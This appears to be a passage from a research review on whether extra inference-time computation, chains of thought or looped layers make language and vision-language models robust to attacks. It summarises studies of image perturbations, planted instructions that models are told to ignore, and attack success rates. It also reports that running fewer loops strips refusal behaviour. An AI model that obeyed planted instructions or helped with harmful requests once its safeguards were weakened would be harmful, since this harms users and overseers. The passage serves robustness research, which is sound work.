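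A second experiment varied inference-time compute. The model had to name an object's shape, colour or texture while the attacker tried to force a wrong answer. The prompt contained a sentence that described the object correctly, and told the model to trust it if the picture disagreed. McDonald and colleagues repeated the sentence up to five times and counted how many steps the attack needed. With a budget of 64 out of 255 brightness levels, five repetitions raised the average from 6.2 to 7.4 steps for LLaVA, from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2. FARE gained more with a smaller budget of 16 levels than it did with 64, going from 18.8 to 27.2 steps.

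Serial computation cannot explain these gains. The model reads all five copies of the sentence in a single pass, so they add width but no depth, and a padded transformer can compute only functions in TC0. The repeated sentence also contains the answer. The experiment shows that an adversarially trained model makes better use of helpful text, which is a different ability from computing a harder function.

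The third experiment did use chains of thought. The models labelled the same 200 perturbed photographs, choosing from 30 possible answers:

| Model | Unperturbed, direct answer | Unperturbed, with chain | Perturbed, direct answer | Perturbed, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

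McDonald and colleagues report a significant benefit under attack only for FARE and Delta2, but their threshold was p = 0.01, and LLaVA's gain had p = 0.042. With a chain of thought, LLaVA labelled 13 more of the 200 images correctly and Delta2 labelled 22 more, so the difference between their gains was small. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained 0.5 points (from 27%) and 5 points (from 13%) under attack, so size alone did not make reasoning effective.

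They also lightly trained the image encoder of InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model, against attacks. Thousands of reasoning tokens then raised its accuracy on perturbed photographs significantly, while the original version gained little. But additional reasoning helped less in versions whose training put more weight on adversarial accuracy. The researchers suggest that training had already produced most of the gain available from reasoning. If so, a model can learn to do in a short answer much of what would otherwise require a long one.

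The dependence on earlier training suggests that a lack of computation is not the only cause of vulnerability. LLaVA, FARE and Delta2 have different weights, but they are the same kind of network and can write equally long chains, so they should have much the same expressivity. If LLaVA were vulnerable only because it had too few serial steps, more steps should have helped it too. But LLaVA may use extra steps poorly because of its weights, so computation could still be necessary for robustness without being sufficient.

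These experiments also leave open whether deeper processing of the pixels would help. The image encoder runs once, before the chain begins, so additional tokens deepen only the computation on the vectors it produces. When McDonald and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet LLaVA's written description of each perturbed photograph, more reasoning did not improve Claude's labels. LLaVA described one water bird as a person swimming, and no amount of reasoning could recover the bird from that description.

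### Adding steps without parameters

Looped networks provide a more direct test, because researchers can change the number of steps while the weights stay the same. Ouro, introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), is a family of language models that run their whole stack of layers up to four times for each token. Looping did not increase how much a model could memorise, which stayed at about 2 bits per parameter with one loop or four. But on nested arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, a two-layer model scored 7.5% with one loop and 78.0% with six.

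In another test, on 330 harmful requests, Ouro's answers kept getting safer as the number of loops increased to eight, twice the number used in training. At first sight, this supports the computation view, since the model became better at separating harmful from harmless requests while its parameters stayed the same.

A later experiment suggests another explanation. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) found that cutting a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro from four loops to two raised the share of harmful requests it helped with from 3.8% to 20.5%, while it kept 89% of its accuracy on maths problems. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's internal vectors to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Given one of each, the classifier would rank the harmful request higher 96.7% of the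 time after one loop and 98.6% after four. The model had thus almost fully computed the distinction after one loop, but did not yet act on it.

Azizi and colleagues restored much of this behaviour by changing the training. Standard safety training adjusts a model's answers at the last loop only. After this training, Huginn, another looped model, helped with 19.4% of harmful requests when run for four loops. When the researchers instead chose a loop at random for each training example, it helped with at most 4.0% at every depth from 1 to 32 loops. Since the shallow model can express the safer behaviour, its earlier failures were at least partly failures of training.

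After the new training, another version of Ouro still refused 58.5% of harmless requests with one loop and 17.6% with four. It refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones, by about 40 percentage points with one loop and 80 with four. Additional loops may therefore help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, though more extensive training might achieve the same result with one loop.

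Most of these requests were direct, with no attempt to trick the model. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, added attacks and found that more loops often made Ouro less safe. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded:

| Model and request | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, direct | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
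| Ouro 1.4B, under attack | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Ouro 2.6B, direct | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Ouro 2.6B, under attack | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |

A model with one loop may resist an attack because it fails to interpret the attacker's instructions, much as happened with OpenAI's models when they did very little reasoning. More computation helps the model follow both the user's instructions and the attacker's.

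Further training can change this. Wang, Qi and colleagues trained the smaller model for safety at several depths, which updated its existing weights and added about 0.02% more parameters. At four loops, attack success fell from 61.1% to 4.2%. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 10.0% to 6.0% on one test and rose from 10.1% to 14.1% on another, so indiscriminate refusal does not explain the improvement. Training did not change the number of serial steps, which strongly supports the learning view for this task.

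For images, *Reframing Neural Networks* (2021) offers better evidence for the computation view. It studied recurrent networks that refine their internal representation of a picture over several iterations. More iterations hardly changed the error on ordinary images but substantially reduced the error under attack. These iterations process the picture itself, whereas a chain of thought after a fixed encoder works only from the encoder's output. The benefit might come from serial computation, or from finishing a calculation that fewer iterations leave incomplete. Repeated processing can also make an attack harder to optimise, so the networks might be less robust against a stronger attack.

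Human vision raises a similar question, since people with more time can process a picture for longer. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people images perturbed to fool several computer vision models. Under time pressure, the perturbations influenced the labels people chose. This fits the idea that robust vision needs several steps of processing. But more viewing time also lets a person look at different parts of the picture and collect more evidence, so any protection it gives might not come from additional serial computation.

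### Whether the tasks lie outside TC0

Expressivity can explain a gain in robustness only if the attack turns a task that the model can do in one pass into one that it cannot. The planted parity and permutation tasks work this way, but most of the tasks in these experiments do not seem to.

OpenAI's arithmetic task is the easiest to analyse. A robust classifier has to find the end of the marked block, read the question after it, and add or multiply two numbers. Attention can find the marker, addition is in AC0, and multiplication is in TC0, so a fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can do the whole task. Competition maths may require a long serial calculation even without an attacker, and ignoring a marked block adds only a constant number of steps.

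The other tasks are harder to place in a complexity class because no one has an exact definition of a harmful request or a planted instruction. The linear classifier recognised harmful requests after a single loop, which suggests that recognising many of them takes little depth. Working out the purpose of some requests could take a long series of dependent steps, but the standard tests do not vary the number of steps. No one has measured how many layers a network needs to label photographs robustly.

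A chain of thought can still help greatly on tasks inside TC0. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought answers in three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, without an adversary. Chains of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of maths problems, but by only 0 to 4.6 points on two sets of mostly factual questions. On programming, the effect ranged from a loss of 28.7 points in the smallest model to a gain of 23.2 points in the largest.

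The study labels the maths problems P-complete and the factual questions TC0, but these labels are rough guesses. The problems in one of the maths sets take two to eight steps, and a constant-depth circuit can carry out any fixed number of simple steps. Another language model classified the questions by the kind of computation they require, and its labels agreed poorly with the study's. The models may also have seen some of the factual questions in training. Kurtulush notes that the theorem behind the study guarantees failure only for prompts far longer than any computer could store.

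The large gain on maths is therefore more likely to come from trained models not using all their depth than from the problems being beyond a single pass. Writing the steps down probably helps these models do what the same architecture with other weights could do in a single pass. Longer reasoning might improve robustness in the same way, which would be a practical benefit of serial computation but would not mean that robust classification requires more expressivity.

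### Rival explanations

Better instruction following explains the largest part of the results. Wu and colleagues say their models resisted planted instructions mainly because the prompt told them to ignore such instructions, and longer reasoning helped them notice and apply this rule. The benefit was largest where the rule was clear and in the prompt, and smallest for direct harmful requests, where the model had to rely on rules learned in training. The benefit also depended on whether the model could still follow instructions when an image was perturbed. However, this explanation leaves open how the model follows a rule internally, which might itself involve several serial steps.

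A longer chain may also help by giving the model more chances to read the input, since each new token can direct attention to a different part of the text. In an example from Zaremba and colleagues, the model generates 42 as a possible answer, identifies the instruction to give that answer as part of the block it should ignore, and returns to the actual question. With images, one chain from the adversarially trained InternVL mentioned a weevil's characteristic snout 28 times. The original version's chain mentioned it four times, described it as absent and gave the wrong label. Rereading overlaps with serial computation, because what the model attends to next depends on what it has already found. Unlike computation that has to be serial, though, rereading might be replaced by a single pass with better weights that attends to all the relevant parts of the input at once.

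Averaging could also help, since a long chain may contain several attempts at the same question and the model can choose the most common answer. A known defence for image classifiers similarly adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a vote among the predictions. But an attack may mislead all the attempts in the same way. The evidence for this explanation is also thin, and nobody seems to have measured how many independent attempts a typical chain contains.

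The remaining possibility is that the chain of thought computes something a single forward pass cannot. This fits the results on maths problems and is hard to rule out for any natural task, but none of the experiments requires this explanation. It also does not predict the gains from repeating a sentence in the prompt, the higher attack success with more loops, or the large improvement from safety training at a fixed number of loops.

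### Controls that would separate the explanations

Several controls could distinguish serial computation from the alternatives. Researchers have tried parts of some of them under attack:

| Control | Expected result if the gain needs serial computation | Tried under attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the relevant instruction or hint without a chain | no gain | yes, with gains in adversarially trained models |
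| Replace the chain with filler tokens | the gain disappears | only with random tokens at the start of an answer |
| Replace one long chain with a vote among many short ones, using the same total compute | most of the gain disappears | apparently not |
| Vary the number of loops and train the model separately at each | the gain remains after training | partly, for refusals |
| Use planted tasks that need a known number of serial steps | only the serial task benefits | apparently not |

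Filler tokens are difficult to use as a control because they can change a model's behaviour in other ways. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that 50 dots raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on adding two recalled facts from 21.1% to 24.1%, and that 50 counting tokens raised a Kimi model's from 27.3% to 35.6%. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that lists of animals or colours reduced one large model's accuracy on multiplication from as much as 90.6% to almost zero. Neither study included an attacker. A robustness test would have to use several kinds of filler and check how each affects accuracy on unattacked inputs.

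If filler preserved the gain, a serial chain would clearly be unnecessary. Losing the gain would be harder to interpret, because the model might never have learned to use the filler, even though a padded transformer with other weights could do the task.

The same problem arises with parallel compute. A fair test could compare one chain of 16,000 tokens with a vote among 16 chains of 1,000. If the vote were just as robust, the task would not need a chain longer than 1,000 tokens. If it were less robust, the cause might be a lack of serial steps, or an attack that misleads most of the short chains in the same way. Wu and colleagues describe the robustness of such parallel methods as largely unexplored.

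Planted tasks would avoid much of this ambiguity because their depth is known. For example, researchers could give a model lists of permutations of five objects and label them by two rules. The first rule uses the position to which the permutations most often send the first object, which a single pass can find by counting. The second uses the first object's position after all the permutations have been applied in order, which takes about one step per permutation to find unless TC0 contains NC1. Both versions have five labels and use the same text format as the planted permutation task.

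The theory predicts that if the adversary erases the label at the start of the text, a model without a chain can still learn the counting version but fails on long lists in the tracking version, while a model with a chain can learn both. Better instruction following would not produce this pattern. Testing this would require training that includes texts with an erased label, and lists longer than the 64 permutations that eight-layer models could mostly handle without a chain in experiments by He and colleagues. He and colleagues' test with filler tokens already confirms part of the prediction for unattacked inputs.

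Success on this task would show that trained models can use a chain to become robust, as the theory predicts, but not that natural tasks are similar. A more realistic test could vary how many steps a model needs to recognise an attack. A long document might say who may give instructions, with each person's authority depending on someone named elsewhere in the text. The attacker could add an instruction from a person without authority. Checking that person's authority could take a single lookup or require following as many as 50 links from one person to the next. If longer reasoning helped more as the number of links grew, while filler tokens and short parallel chains did not, serial computation would be the most likely explanation.
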